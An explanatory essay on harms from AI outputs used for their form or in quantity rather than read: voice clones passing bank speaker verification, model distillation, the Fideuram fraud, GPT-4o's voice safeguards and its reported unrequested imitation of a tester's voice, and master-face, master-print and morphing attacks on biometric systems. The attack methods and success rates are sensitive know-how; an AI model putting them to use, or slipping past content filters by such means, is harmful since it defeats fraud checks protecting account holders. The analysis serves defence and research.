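# Harms from AI outputs used as raw material rather than read

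## The difference between reading an output and using it

AI models produce text, images, sound and computer code in reply to requests, and most work on making them safe concerns the content of those outputs. Developers worry that an answer will include instructions for making a weapon or encourage a distressed person to hurt themselves. But some outputs do harm even though their content is harmless. A short recording in the right voice can get a caller past a bank's security check. Enough ordinary answers to ordinary questions can help train a competitor's model. In cases like these, the harm comes from someone using the output, and nobody needs to learn anything from it.

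Several banks let customers identify themselves on the telephone by saying "my voice is my password". The sentence does nothing when typed on a page, and the bank's software is meant to reject it when it is spoken in a stranger's synthetic voice. But the same sentence in a clone of the customer's voice can let the caller in. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, BBC reporter Shari Vahl recounts trying this on her own accounts at Santander and Halifax, where both systems accepted the clone. She was calling from her registered phone number, so a thief would have needed her phone as well as her voice.

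The words and their meaning are the same all three times, so a transcript would not show which one was the break-in. Only the sound changed, and it matters because the call is answered by speaker verification software, which decides whether a recording comes from a particular person.

### The paraphrase test

An output serves as raw material when someone uses it for what they can make or do with it, rather than for what it tells a reader. ("Reader" here includes listeners and viewers.) When it is unclear which is happening, one test is to replace the output with a paraphrase that tells a reader the same thing, and ask whether the harm would remain. If it would, the harm probably came from what the output said. If it wouldn't, the output had value in form, meaning it was useful because of features that a paraphrase destroys, such as the sound of a voice.

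"Paraphrase" needs a slightly broader meaning for things other than text. For a recording, it means another speaker reading the same words, and for a picture, it means a different picture of the same scene or a written description. Converting a recording to another file format, or writing out a list of digits as words, does not count as paraphrase because it keeps everything in the original.

The cloned voice is a clear case, because the account should stay locked if somebody else reads the same sentence aloud. A biometric template, the list of numbers that a recognition system stores to represent a face, fingerprint or voice, is perhaps even clearer. A person who looks at the numbers learns almost nothing from them. That person would learn at least as much from the note "this is a template of Anna's face", but the note will not match Anna's face in any system.

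Imitation of an artist's or writer's style also passes the test. Suppose a model writes a novel in the manner of a living author. A retelling in flat prose keeps the plot but loses whatever made the book a substitute for the author's own. If the complaint were that the model had stolen the author's plot, it would apply to the retelling too. That is some reason to think the test draws the right distinction.

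The test needs more care when applied to the removal of watermarks, which are visible or hidden marks in a text, image or recording that show its origin or owner. If an AI tool removes a photo agency's logo from a picture, the harm lies in having that exact photograph without the mark. A description of the scene is no use to anyone who wanted the photograph, so the value is in the form. Text watermarks are harder to classify because they typically consist of slight biases in word choice and style, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of AI risks and safeguards. Once such a watermark is removed, a paraphrase of the text is also unmarked, so the harm survives paraphrasing and the test seems to place the value in the content. It is better to apply the test to the watermark itself, which belongs to the form because a bias in word choice is not part of the text's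 meaning.

The paraphrase test is unreliable for some marks of origin, because they depend on an output's meaning rather than its form. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) describes a watermarking method that generates several candidate outputs, assigns each a code based on its meaning, and uses a secret key to choose among them. An edit that preserves the meaning, as the method represents it, will probably leave the watermark in place.

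### When a paraphrase changes little

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), does not fit this distinction neatly. If the outputs were useful because of their exact wording, a student trained on paraphrases should do much worse than one trained on the originals.

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, ran nearly this experiment while testing ways for companies to protect their models. A teacher model answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. A second model then rewrote the answers at three strengths, from cautious to very free, and a smaller student model trained on each rewritten set. On a test of 500 competition mathematics problems, the three students scored 66.0%, 63.4% and 69.4%, compared with 67.8% for a student trained on the original answers. The freest rewriting produced the best score, which suggests that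 the differences are mostly noise.

The result is limited because teacher and student came from the same family of models, and because comparing original and paraphrased answers does not show how much the student gained from its teacher. Still, much of the value can survive a paraphrase. According to Jiang, this is because distillation copies the mapping from questions to good answers, which is also what the paying customer wants, so an answer that is useful to the customer is useful to the copier.

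The harm in distillation comes from the number of answers collected, since a worked solution to a quadratic equation contains nothing dangerous. The paraphrase test alone misses this and would put distillation beside bomb-making instructions, among the harms that come from an output's content. An output has value in quantity when it is ordinary in itself and becomes useful only with very many like it. This can be checked by keeping the output word for word and cutting the number to one. A single recording in a customer's voice still threatens her account, so its value isn't in quantity, while a single worked solution is only help with homework.

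Both notions are necessary. With only value in form, distillation drops out of the class. With only value in quantity, the cloned voice does.

### Dangerous information, assembled texts and lies

The most familiar account of harm from true information is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type is the data hazard, which comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Another is the idea hazard, which comes from a general idea, even without the details. A dangerous idea is still dangerous after it has been translated, summarised or read aloud in a different voice.

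The paraphrase test alone does not exclude data hazards, such as a dangerous genetic sequence. A loose description of the sequence would leave out the exact letters that matter, so by that test its value is in its form. But an expert who saw only the sequence could recognise what it was, and it is dangerous whoever holds it. By contrast, whether a recording of a woman saying a harmless sentence is dangerous depends on whose voice it is, whether she agreed, and what it is played to. The definition therefore needs its second condition, that someone who examined the output's content by itself would find nothing wrong with it.

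Bostrom deliberately excludes false information and, in a footnote, speech that acts by being uttered, such as a dictator's order to invade. A spoken password also gets something done, but it works only in its exact words, while the dictator could phrase the order differently and the troops would still move.

Some entries in Bostrom's list come closer. An intellectual property hazard is the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property and weakens the company's position, which fairly describes what a developer fears from distillation. An information infrastructure misuse hazard arises when a system works exactly as specified but serves a harmful purpose. A signaling hazard comes from what an utterance reveals about the person who makes it. The cloned voice almost fits this last category, but it conveys false information about the speaker, and Bostrom is writing about true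 information.

The evocation hazard is the most instructive of the near misses. A vivid description can set off states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not. Paraphrasing it dryly removes the harm, so the paraphrase test alone would count this as a case of value in form. But the harm comes from someone reading the description. The paraphrase test is therefore better treated as a good sign of use as raw material than as the definition of it.

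Assembly resembles distillation in that both use several outputs that are each harmless, but it is a separate problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a person can build a forbidden text out of individually permissible parts. A reader who saw the finished text would object to it. In distillation, the collected outputs can still be unobjectionable, as ten thousand answers to mathematics problems would be.

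A lie does harm by being believed, so rewording it generally doesn't remove the harm. A cloned recording can do harm through its sound, even though its words may be true. When the listener is a person, the two can mix. A father who hears his daughter's cloned voice ask for money is deceived by both a false story and a convincing sound. People can also be misled without any false output. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, describe someone who has a model summarise news stories accurately and then adds a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false material did.

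Those news summaries are harmless outputs that end up doing harm, but they are not raw material in the sense meant here, because people read them and any other accurate summary would serve as well. They belong to the wider category of harm that depends on context. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that whether a model's behavior is harmful can depend almost entirely on circumstances its developers cannot see while they are building it. Using an output as raw material is one way this can happen.

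### How developers screen outputs

The usual safeguards work on content, so it matters whether an output's content reveals its potential for harm. A language model, an AI model that writes text, first learns from a very large amount of writing how text tends to continue. At that stage it will continue almost anything. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that answers like the well-rated ones become more likely. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse, which is roughly how refusal training works. Developers also stage attacks on their own models and train the models to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this practice as almost universal for the most advanced models, and as imperfect.

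Traditional refusal training teaches a model to either comply or decline based on the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI shifted the focus to the answer. Training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, so the model can give a partial answer to a borderline question while staying within the rules. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness. However, models do not yet behave as intended consistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on the same underlying task under different apparent intentions and found that some changed their behaviour after minor rewording. All these methods are forms of content-focused safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or change its answer based on the content of the request and the answer.

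An output filter is a separate program that examines an answer after the model has written it and before the user sees it. (An input filter does the same for the request.) Glukhov and colleagues give a compact definition. Let P be the set of texts that the developer permits. For any text x, the filter f works as follows:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is some permitted replacement, such as "I am unable to answer". The developer may define P by a list of banned words or, more ambitiously, by meaning. In either case the only thing the filter has to go on is x. Where x goes next does not appear in the formula. "My voice is my password" is in P on any sensible definition, and it is still in P when the next stop is a bank. A filter that worked on the recording instead of the words might do better, but only if it had some means of telling whose voice it was and whether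 that person had agreed.

A system-level control is any safeguard outside the model's judgement. Examples include filters, even though they also look at content, as well as checks on who holds an account, limits on who gets access to a model, and checks by whoever receives the output. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse should sit mainly at the receiving end. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect reviewing an account to be far easier than judging a single request, because an account may contain hundreds of requests and an analyst can take time over them.

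They do make exceptions. For example, they want models to refuse to produce sexual imagery of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it afterwards. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements on either side and holds that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. Given the exceptions, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Developers increasingly combine both kinds of safeguard, putting filters and monitors around a safety-trained model.

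### Hard examples

Malicious code falls outside the class of outputs that do harm as raw material, even though it does its damage when a computer runs it and nobody needs to read it. The harm comes from the code's function. Another program with the same function does the same damage, even if it is written in another programming language and every line is different. A filter can therefore judge the code by its function, though this may be difficult. Glukhov and colleagues use a classical theorem to show that no procedure can determine what every possible program does. Function is still the right thing to check, even when a filter misjudges it. The cloned sentence is different because its words contain nothing harmful for a filter to detect.

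If a model produces a picture of a whole passport, with the name and number in place, a filter can flag it as a forged document. That picture falls outside this class of harms because its content reveals the forgery. A portrait of a face against a pale background belongs to the class because it contains nothing to flag and its value is in its form. It becomes a forgery when somebody attaches it to an application under a false name. A description of the face would be useless for that purpose, and so would a photo of another person with the same hair and glasses.

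The fraudulent email in a manager's writing style is the hardest of the three cases. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, "are just regular emails". The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which is not shown to the model, so a model could refuse to write all such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The email's harm therefore depends on context, but that alone doesn't make it raw material, because the email works by telling an employee to do something, and that instruction would remain if the email were reworded.

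Rewriting the email removes the manager's turn of phrase, but how much of the harm this removes will vary from one office to the next. An employee who acts on any urgent message would have fallen for the plain version as well. For a more careful employee, the familiar manner may be the only thing that made the message credible, as a familiar voice would on the telephone. Age UK's *AI scams* advises that "it's the request that matters, not how polished it looks", which amounts to telling people to paraphrase the message in their heads. The harm probably comes partly from the deceptive request and partly from the style, in proportions that have to be established case by case.

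### The lack of a common name

The literature does not seem to have a settled name for this class of harm. Existing taxonomies sort cases by what the wrongdoer is doing or by the field that deals with them. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) separates tactics that exploit a model's abilities from attacks on AI systems. These tactics include "impersonation", as when a synthetic audio clip claims to come from a famous politician, and "appropriated likeness", as when a synthetic image puts a celebrity in a country they have never visited. Both tactics include outputs that fool people and outputs that might fool a machine.

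Sources use several labels for harms from cloned voices alone. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) lists "biometric authentication failure" among cybersecurity risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses voice clones under AI-generated content and criminal activity, alongside blackmail and fake intimate images. A March 2026 explainer from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ calls voice spoofing a type of biometric fraud. The vocabulary for distillation is different, with Jiang writing of attacks on a company's model and the theft of knowledge. "Use as raw material" is only a description, and no shared term would lead someone searching for work on cloned voices to the work on distillation.

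## Voice samples

Voice cloning starts with a recording of the person to be imitated. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a process that uses two neural networks. The encoder reduces the recording to a representation of the speaker's voice. The decoder can then apply that representation to new text or to a recording of somebody else, whose words come out in the first speaker's voice.

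If r is the recording, t the new text, E the encoder and D the decoder, the result is

audio = D(t, E(r)).

The representation E(r) is a list of numbers that captures roughly what stays the same when a person says different things, such as pitch and accent. Engineers say the decoder is "conditioned" on this list because changing the list changes how the same text sounds. A transcript of the audio contains the text t but not the recording r. If someone replaces a hired actor's recording with a bank customer's, the transcript stays the same, so any filter that works on transcripts gives the same result.

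*Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) reports that by 2020 models could clone a voice from fifteen seconds of audio. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* cites an experiment in which three seconds gave an 85% match to the original speaker, though such a figure depends on the scoring method. Bukingolts also notes that a model can imitate people who are not in its training data, so leaving someone out of the data does not protect their voice.

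OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that can converse aloud, says the company transcribed both sides of a conversation, ran its text moderation program on the transcripts and blocked output in the most serious categories. OpenAI also tested refusals by converting written test questions to speech and scoring transcripts of the spoken answers. The model avoided unsafe answers in 99% of the typed tests and 100% of the spoken ones, so what it had learned about refusing in text carried over to speech. But because OpenAI scored the spoken answers from transcripts, the model would have earned the same score whatever voice it used. OpenAI acknowledged that transcripts miss some features of audio, including whether a reply is in the wrong voice.

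### What listeners notice

A synthetic voice sample can persuade a person, pass speaker verification, or be used to make another clone. Most of the listening research is about persuasion. In some experiments, people judge whose voice they are hearing, and in others they judge whether a machine produced it.

Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested listeners with clones of more than 200 speakers. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a paper on the limits of voices as evidence of identity, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The same people were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a machine had produced the recording. The two results are compatible because a listener can find a recording slightly artificial and still recognise the person.

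*VIPBench* (Tang, 2026) found clones less convincing than the earlier study did. In 124,876 judgments, 1,290 listeners decided whether two recordings were of the same speaker. The 9,800 pairs came from 100 public figures and included real recordings, clones and blends of two people's voices. When listeners heard a clone and a real recording of the same speaker, they judged them to be different people in 41% of responses. The clones passed about 59% of the time, compared with 80% in the earlier study. The two studies used different speakers, and the quality of the cloning software probably differed too. Neither figure is a success rate for fraud, because someone who calls many people needs to convince only a few of them.

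Scam calls seem even harder to judge. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some spoken by humans and some synthetic, and on average they did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, which current speech models can reproduce. They also often mistook human recordings for synthetic ones, so people who become more suspicious of voices in general will also hang up on some genuine callers.

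Experience with technology may not help people much in detecting fake voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large 2022 study, built as a game, in which IT workers did no better than others. Native speakers did better than non-native speakers, and older participants were easier to fool. People and detection software also tended to fail on the same kinds of fake, so the software is less useful as a second opinion than its accuracy would suggest.

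Participants in these experiments were paying attention to the voice, whereas someone who answers the phone is usually paying attention to what the caller wants and may already have heard a supporting story.

### The Fideuram fraud

In February 2026, fraudsters obtained about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo. They relied heavily on forged messages and documents, although news reports described the fraud as a case of AI voice cloning.

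The fraud began with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman from someone posing as the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. Following a seizure decree from a Milan court, Williams (2026) reports in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* that the chairman did not know the number, but the message's familiar tone convinced him. The sender described an urgent foreign acquisition that had to stay secret and go through Fideuram.

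According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), a caller then claimed to be a senior lawyer at an international firm and offered to act as intermediary. The chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. Account details followed in emails that appeared to come from the law firm. Williams also reports a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney with forged signatures and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead.

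Posing as Fideuram's chief executive, the fraudsters also sent a WhatsApp message to the bank's head of finance, who would carry out the payments, and told him that the chairman would soon ask for confidential transfers. When the chairman did ask, the request seemed to confirm the message. Eleven transfers left the bank between 23 and 25 February.

The written messages supplied the request and the reason for secrecy, and the emails gave the payment instructions. Paraphrasing any of this would not have changed its effect. The voice added only the apparent word of a man the chairman knew. He would have had good reason to stop if a stranger had read the same lines, so the call is a case of value in form. But without the forged papers, even with a perfect clone, the caller would have had to explain why a law firm was asking for €95 million.

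It is uncertain how much the voice mattered. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) attributes the cloning to two unnamed sources, and Il Post relies on a reconstruction by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. Williams describes someone posing as the lawyer but doesn't mention a synthetic voice, and treats the message to the head of finance as the decisive step. Frauds of this type also existed before good voice clones. Williams describes an earlier ring whose members posed as executives and invented secret takeovers, and one member was sentenced to 43 months in prison in the United States in 2018.

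The imitation played a larger part in two other cases. Il Post recalls a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong in which an employee distrusted a written message about a confidential transaction but was persuaded by a video meeting with a deepfake of a senior finance executive. The loss was $25 million. In 2025 the Italian businessman Massimo Moratti paid almost €1 million after a caller using a simulation of the defence minister's voice asked for ransom money to free kidnapped journalists who did not exist. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* reports that Moratti's money was later recovered.

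Fideuram also got much of its money back. A Portuguese bank that had received some of the transfers reported them as suspicious on 25 February because the payments themselves looked wrong, so it did not need to detect a cloned voice. According to Williams, Fideuram recovered €42.6 million from Hong Kong and another €13.1 million was frozen in Portugal, leaving about €39.5 million missing. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same figure for the loss and names two more banks as victims, while Reuters puts the missing sum at €36 million.

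### How common AI-enabled fraud is

The FBI's annual report on internet crime, published in April 2026, was the first in the series to include a section on AI. The section reported 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

Only a small part of that money is clearly connected with cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts AI-linked investment scams at $632 million, about 70% of the total. Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice account for just over $5 million. Business email fraud, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect payments, accounts for just over $30 million of the AI-linked losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts all business email fraud at $3.05 billion, so about 1% of it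 was AI-linked.

These figures are probably too low. They cover only complaints that mention AI, and people who never realised a voice was synthetic have no reason to mention AI. The listening experiments suggest there may be many such people. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI for a call from a human impressionist, but the FBI warns that the totals could be understated. The categories also don't separate voice cloning from other uses of AI, since an investment scam can use a celebrity's cloned voice or only a well-written website.

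### When the listener is software

Speaker verification software turns a new recording into a representation of the voice and compares it with a stored biometric template. If the two are similar enough, the caller passes. Cloning software is designed to preserve the same features of the voice that verification software measures, and some cloning systems use an encoder taken from a verification system. So it is unsurprising that the clone in Vahl's BBC test got through at both banks, although two successes by one reporter are weak evidence of how often this would happen.

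A bank can demand a closer match, but this also locks out more customers who have a cold or a bad line. More fundamentally, a match shows only that the recording sounds like the customer, not that she is speaking. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* recommends that anyone interpreting a recording as evidence consider synthetic speech as a third explanation, besides the same speaker and a different speaker. Software that chooses only between those two will tend to identify a good clone as the customer.

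People and verification software can also disagree about the same clone. Tang points out that the standard benchmarks test whether a model recovers the correct speaker label, not whether its judgments match those of human listeners. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites experiments in which a difference in accent swayed people's decisions about whether two recordings came from one person. A clone with a slightly wrong accent might therefore fail to convince the customer's sister but pass the bank's software check, or the reverse, so a single measure of clone quality will not predict both results.

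### Clones made from clones

A synthetic recording can also serve as r in the formula, since the encoder will accept any recording of a voice. Bukingolts observes that users can use outputs to generate more before anyone else hears them. Some websites let users build a speech model from sample files and share the model. Someone who downloads it can produce new sentences in the sampled voice without having a recording of the person.

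If an actor licenses a synthetic version of their voice to a company only to narrate audiobooks, the published audiobooks still contain hours of clean speech that somebody else could use to build an unlicensed copy. A longer collection can help train a dedicated model, but a few seconds can be enough for a rough copy, so limiting the number of recordings is a weaker protection here than it would be against distillation.

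Synthetic speech also has harmless uses as raw material. OpenAI used its speech generator, Voice Engine, to turn written test questions into audio for evaluating GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's preset voices

GPT-4o, released in 2024, was an early test of whether a developer could restrict a widely used speech model to approved voices. The model was a single neural network that handled text, images and sound and could generate speech directly. It therefore received the sound of the user's voice as well as the words, and could reproduce either.

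GPT-4o occasionally imitated a user's voice without being asked. In one test, the model shouted "No!" and then continued the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to short, often inaudible messages from users, who might be coughing or driving in a noisy car. The tester had not asked for a voice clone, so refusing requests for clones would not have helped. A transcript would have shown the odd interruption but not whose voice it was in.

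OpenAI's first safeguard was to reward the model during training for answering in its assigned voice, one of a small set of presets recorded with actors. Unlike content-focused safety training, this targets a particular sound, whatever the words are. The second safeguard was a separate classifier that compared the model's voice with the chosen preset as it spoke and cut off the output if the two did not match.

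In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice (a recall of 1.0). The test recordings included other preset voices, human speakers, and clips in which the model had copied a voice from the user's prompt. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that contained a wrong voice, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

Precision depends on how common wrong voices are in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 test conversations contained one. A classifier with perfect recall and a precision of 0.96 would flag all 500 of those and about 21 of the normal ones, a false alarm rate of roughly 4%. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice in ordinary use, the same classifier would flag that one and about 42 normal ones, so most of the interruptions would be mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the mix of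 its test set, so the real false alarm rate could be much lower, but it acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

OpenAI judged the remaining risk of unauthorised voices to be minimal. That is reasonable for a product with a short list of permitted voices, where any other voice is an error, but it does not extend to products designed to speak in a voice the customer supplies.

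### Consent checks and open-weight models

A cloning service has to find out whether the person in the customer's recording agreed to have their voice cloned. The simplest check is a box the customer ticks to declare that they have permission, but this doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. In a stronger check, the person records a statement of consent, and software compares it with the sample. Commercial services have used both.

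The stronger check is another form of speaker verification and has the same weakness. It can establish that the statement and the sample sound like the same person, but a synthetic statement would also sound like that person. Asking for an unpredictable sentence and a quick reply makes old recordings harder to use, but the check still needs a way to tell live speech from generated speech.

OpenAI's classifier runs in its service, beside the model, and consent checks run where a customer uploads a recording. Someone who downloads an open-weight speech model can run it without either. Training towards preset voices does remain in the downloaded model, but the user can train it further on other voices. A developer could publish the decoder and keep the encoder private, limiting users to the representations it supplies, though probably only until somebody built a replacement encoder.

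Good behaviour by commercial services therefore has a limited effect on determined fraudsters. It is still useful, because many people who misuse a voice will use the easiest tool available, and a company with account records can help trace them.

### Voice laws and legitimate uses

Unlike content rules, consent laws protect the voice itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) covers a voice that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether the recording contains the real voice or a simulation. Even a harmless sentence can therefore break the law if it uses someone's voice without their consent. The act also allows lawsuits against suppliers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general speech model would probably fall outside that provision, since most of its uses are lawful.

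In April 2025, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a similar right across the United States by giving people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The European Union's AI Act emphasises disclosure instead. Bukingolts cites its Article 50, which requires certain AI-generated content to be identified as such. Disclosure helps audiences who might otherwise be misled, but an actor can still lose work to a clearly labelled clone.

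None of these laws will deter a gang that is already committing bank fraud. They matter more to companies that can be traced and have something to lose, and may push them towards stronger consent checks. Deciding whose consent is needed can also be difficult. Bukingolts gives the example of cloning a television character's voice, which also imitates the actor who played the part.

Bukingolts distinguishes between the operator who uses the system, the target whose characteristics it imitates, and the audience. In many legitimate uses, the operator and the target are the same person. In July 2024, the US congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, whose speech had deteriorated because of a neurological disease, addressed the House of Representatives using an AI model of her earlier voice. Film companies can also use cloning to dub an actor into another language while keeping the sound of the original performance.

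A rule that allows only preset voices would prevent both uses. A consent check that requires a freshly spoken sentence would still work for the film actor, but it could exclude people who have lost their speech, for whom a clone is most valuable. To help them, a service has to accept old recordings and establish consent another way, such as through identity documents or a clinician who knows the patient.

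## Faces, fingerprints and biometric templates

Like speaker verification, face and fingerprint recognition compares a biometric template stored at enrolment with one made from a new photograph or scan. For faces, a neural network produces the template, which is often a list of 512 numbers. Many fingerprint systems instead record minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits.

If M is the program that makes templates, a the enrolled picture, b the new one and s a measure of similarity, the rule is

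accept if s(M(a), M(b)) ≥ θ, and reject otherwise,

where θ is the threshold. Two photographs of one person never give exactly the same numbers, because lighting, expression and age vary, so the threshold has to leave some room for difference. Impostors can use that room too.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold, the score required for a match, lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports one test in which a threshold of 0.38 gave a false match rate of 1%, and 0.51 gave 0.1%. Scores from different products can't be compared directly. In slides by Patrick Grother of the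 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a score of 0.41 is a strong match for one company's 2025 software, while 0.56 is a failed match for another company's 2014 software. Researchers therefore compare systems at the same false match rate, usually 0.1%.

The rule doesn't depend on what the picture would mean to a person. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues generated visibly distorted fingerprints, and matching software still found around 20 minutiae in each.

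Four kinds of image can get past such a system, and they differ in whom they match:

| Image | Where it comes from | Whom it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Many-person sample | A search for a face or fingerprint that resembles many strangers | A sizeable share of the people enrolled |
| Morph | Photographs of two people | Both of them |
| Reconstructed image | A stolen template | The person the template describes |
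| Synthetic identity photo | An image generator | Nobody real; it gives a face to an invented person |

### Samples that match many people

At a false match rate of 0.1%, a stranger has one chance in 1,000 on each try. Five independent tries succeed with probability

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5%. A sample that matches 20% of the people enrolled succeeds one time in five on the first try, against someone the attacker knows nothing about. A limit of five tries holds an ordinary impostor to 0.5% but does little against this.

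The 20% figure is close to what researchers have measured. Bontrager and colleagues tuned a synthetic fingerprint to one commercial matching program, then tested it on 360 people whose prints were not used in the tuning. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the synthetic fingerprint matched 22.5% of them. An earlier method, which produced templates but no images, had reached 6.6%.

But the gap between 0.1% and 22.5% overstates the synthetic print's advantage. Phone sensors are too small to capture a whole fingerprint, so Bontrager and colleagues stored 12 partial prints per person and counted a match with any of them. A random stranger's print would also have had 12 chances to match, or about a 1.2% chance overall if the chances are independent. The synthetic print was therefore about 19 times as likely to match as a random one. At the stricter false match rate of 0.01%, it matched only 1.1% of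 people. On two other programs, for which the researchers had not tuned their prints, the results at the 0.1% rate ranged from 0.8% to 23%.

In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) tried the same idea with whole faces. For each of three recognition programs, they found a single "master face" that matched between 17% and 22% of people held back for testing, even though whole faces ought to be harder to attack than the partial prints used in the fingerprint attack. Sets of nine faces matched 44% to 64%, although here the search and the test used the same 5,749 people. Many of the master faces looked old. Shmelkin and colleagues suggest that the older white men in the collection varied less than younger ones, so one face could match more of them.

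These results do not seem to carry over to newer software. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested the published master faces on six more recent recognition programs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as an ordinary stranger's photograph would. They think a master face exploits areas where a particular program places different people's templates close together. They also calculated the largest share of people a master face could match if a program spread the templates perfectly evenly. At the threshold they chose, the maximum was 12.5% if templates were points on a circle and 7.5% if they were points on a sphere. They estimate that the share becomes negligible with the hundreds of dimensions in real templates.

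This doesn't show that newer programs would resist faces tuned to them. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) made master faces for more recent programs and reported high success rates for faces that fool flat and three-dimensional recognition at once. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) proposed ways to build sets of fingerprints that cover different people, which matters because retrying a failed fingerprint doesn't help. The danger is probably greatest where an attacker can get a copy of the software and experiment on it. The one-in-five figure is likely far too high for a bank that uses recent software and keeps it private.

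### Morphs that match two people

A morph blends two people's photographs into one face that resembles both. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the problem with a story about a wanted criminal who cannot use his own passport. If a friend applies for a passport with a morph of their two faces, both may be able to travel on it. The passport is genuine, so it passes every check for forgery.

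*Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2014 paper as the first thorough test of commercial face recognition against morphs. In the 2019 paper's own example, the software accepted scores above 0.5, a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%. Photographs of the two people whose faces were blended scored 0.03 against each other but between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph, high enough for the software to match it to both of them.

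In *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, Ferrara and Franco (2022) later tested several collections of morphs on three leading commercial programs. They used the 0.1% setting that Frontex, the EU's border agency, advises for automatic passport gates. On average, both contributors matched between 52% and 95% of the morphs, depending on the collection. The averages were lowest for the collection whose live photographs simulated a border gate, which is probably the most realistic.

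Better recognition software has not solved this. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a running public evaluation, measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when the false match rate is 0.01%. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in 2026. Over seven years, leading developers' programs had become much less likely to reject the right person, but only slightly less vulnerable to morphs, if at all.

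Better face recognition seems to affect master faces and morphs differently because they exploit different things. A master face works when the program places different people's faces close together, and better training spreads them out. A morph resembles both contributors, so a program that can recognise a traveller after ten years of ageing will tend to accept it. *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) found the same trade-off between two older programs, where the less accurate one, VGG-Face, was also harder to fool with a morph.

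Human inspectors can't be relied on to catch morphs. In four experiments by Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, people made many errors when they tried to spot high-quality ones. Detection software has improved. In 2020, NIST reported that every detector submitted so far generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine photographs. By August 2025, NIST reported that the best detectors that examine a single photograph caught up to 100% of morphs at the same false alarm rate, if their training had included morphs made with the same software. When the software was unfamiliar, they could catch well below 40%. Detectors that also use a second photograph, known to be genuine, were more consistent, and the best caught 72% to 90%.

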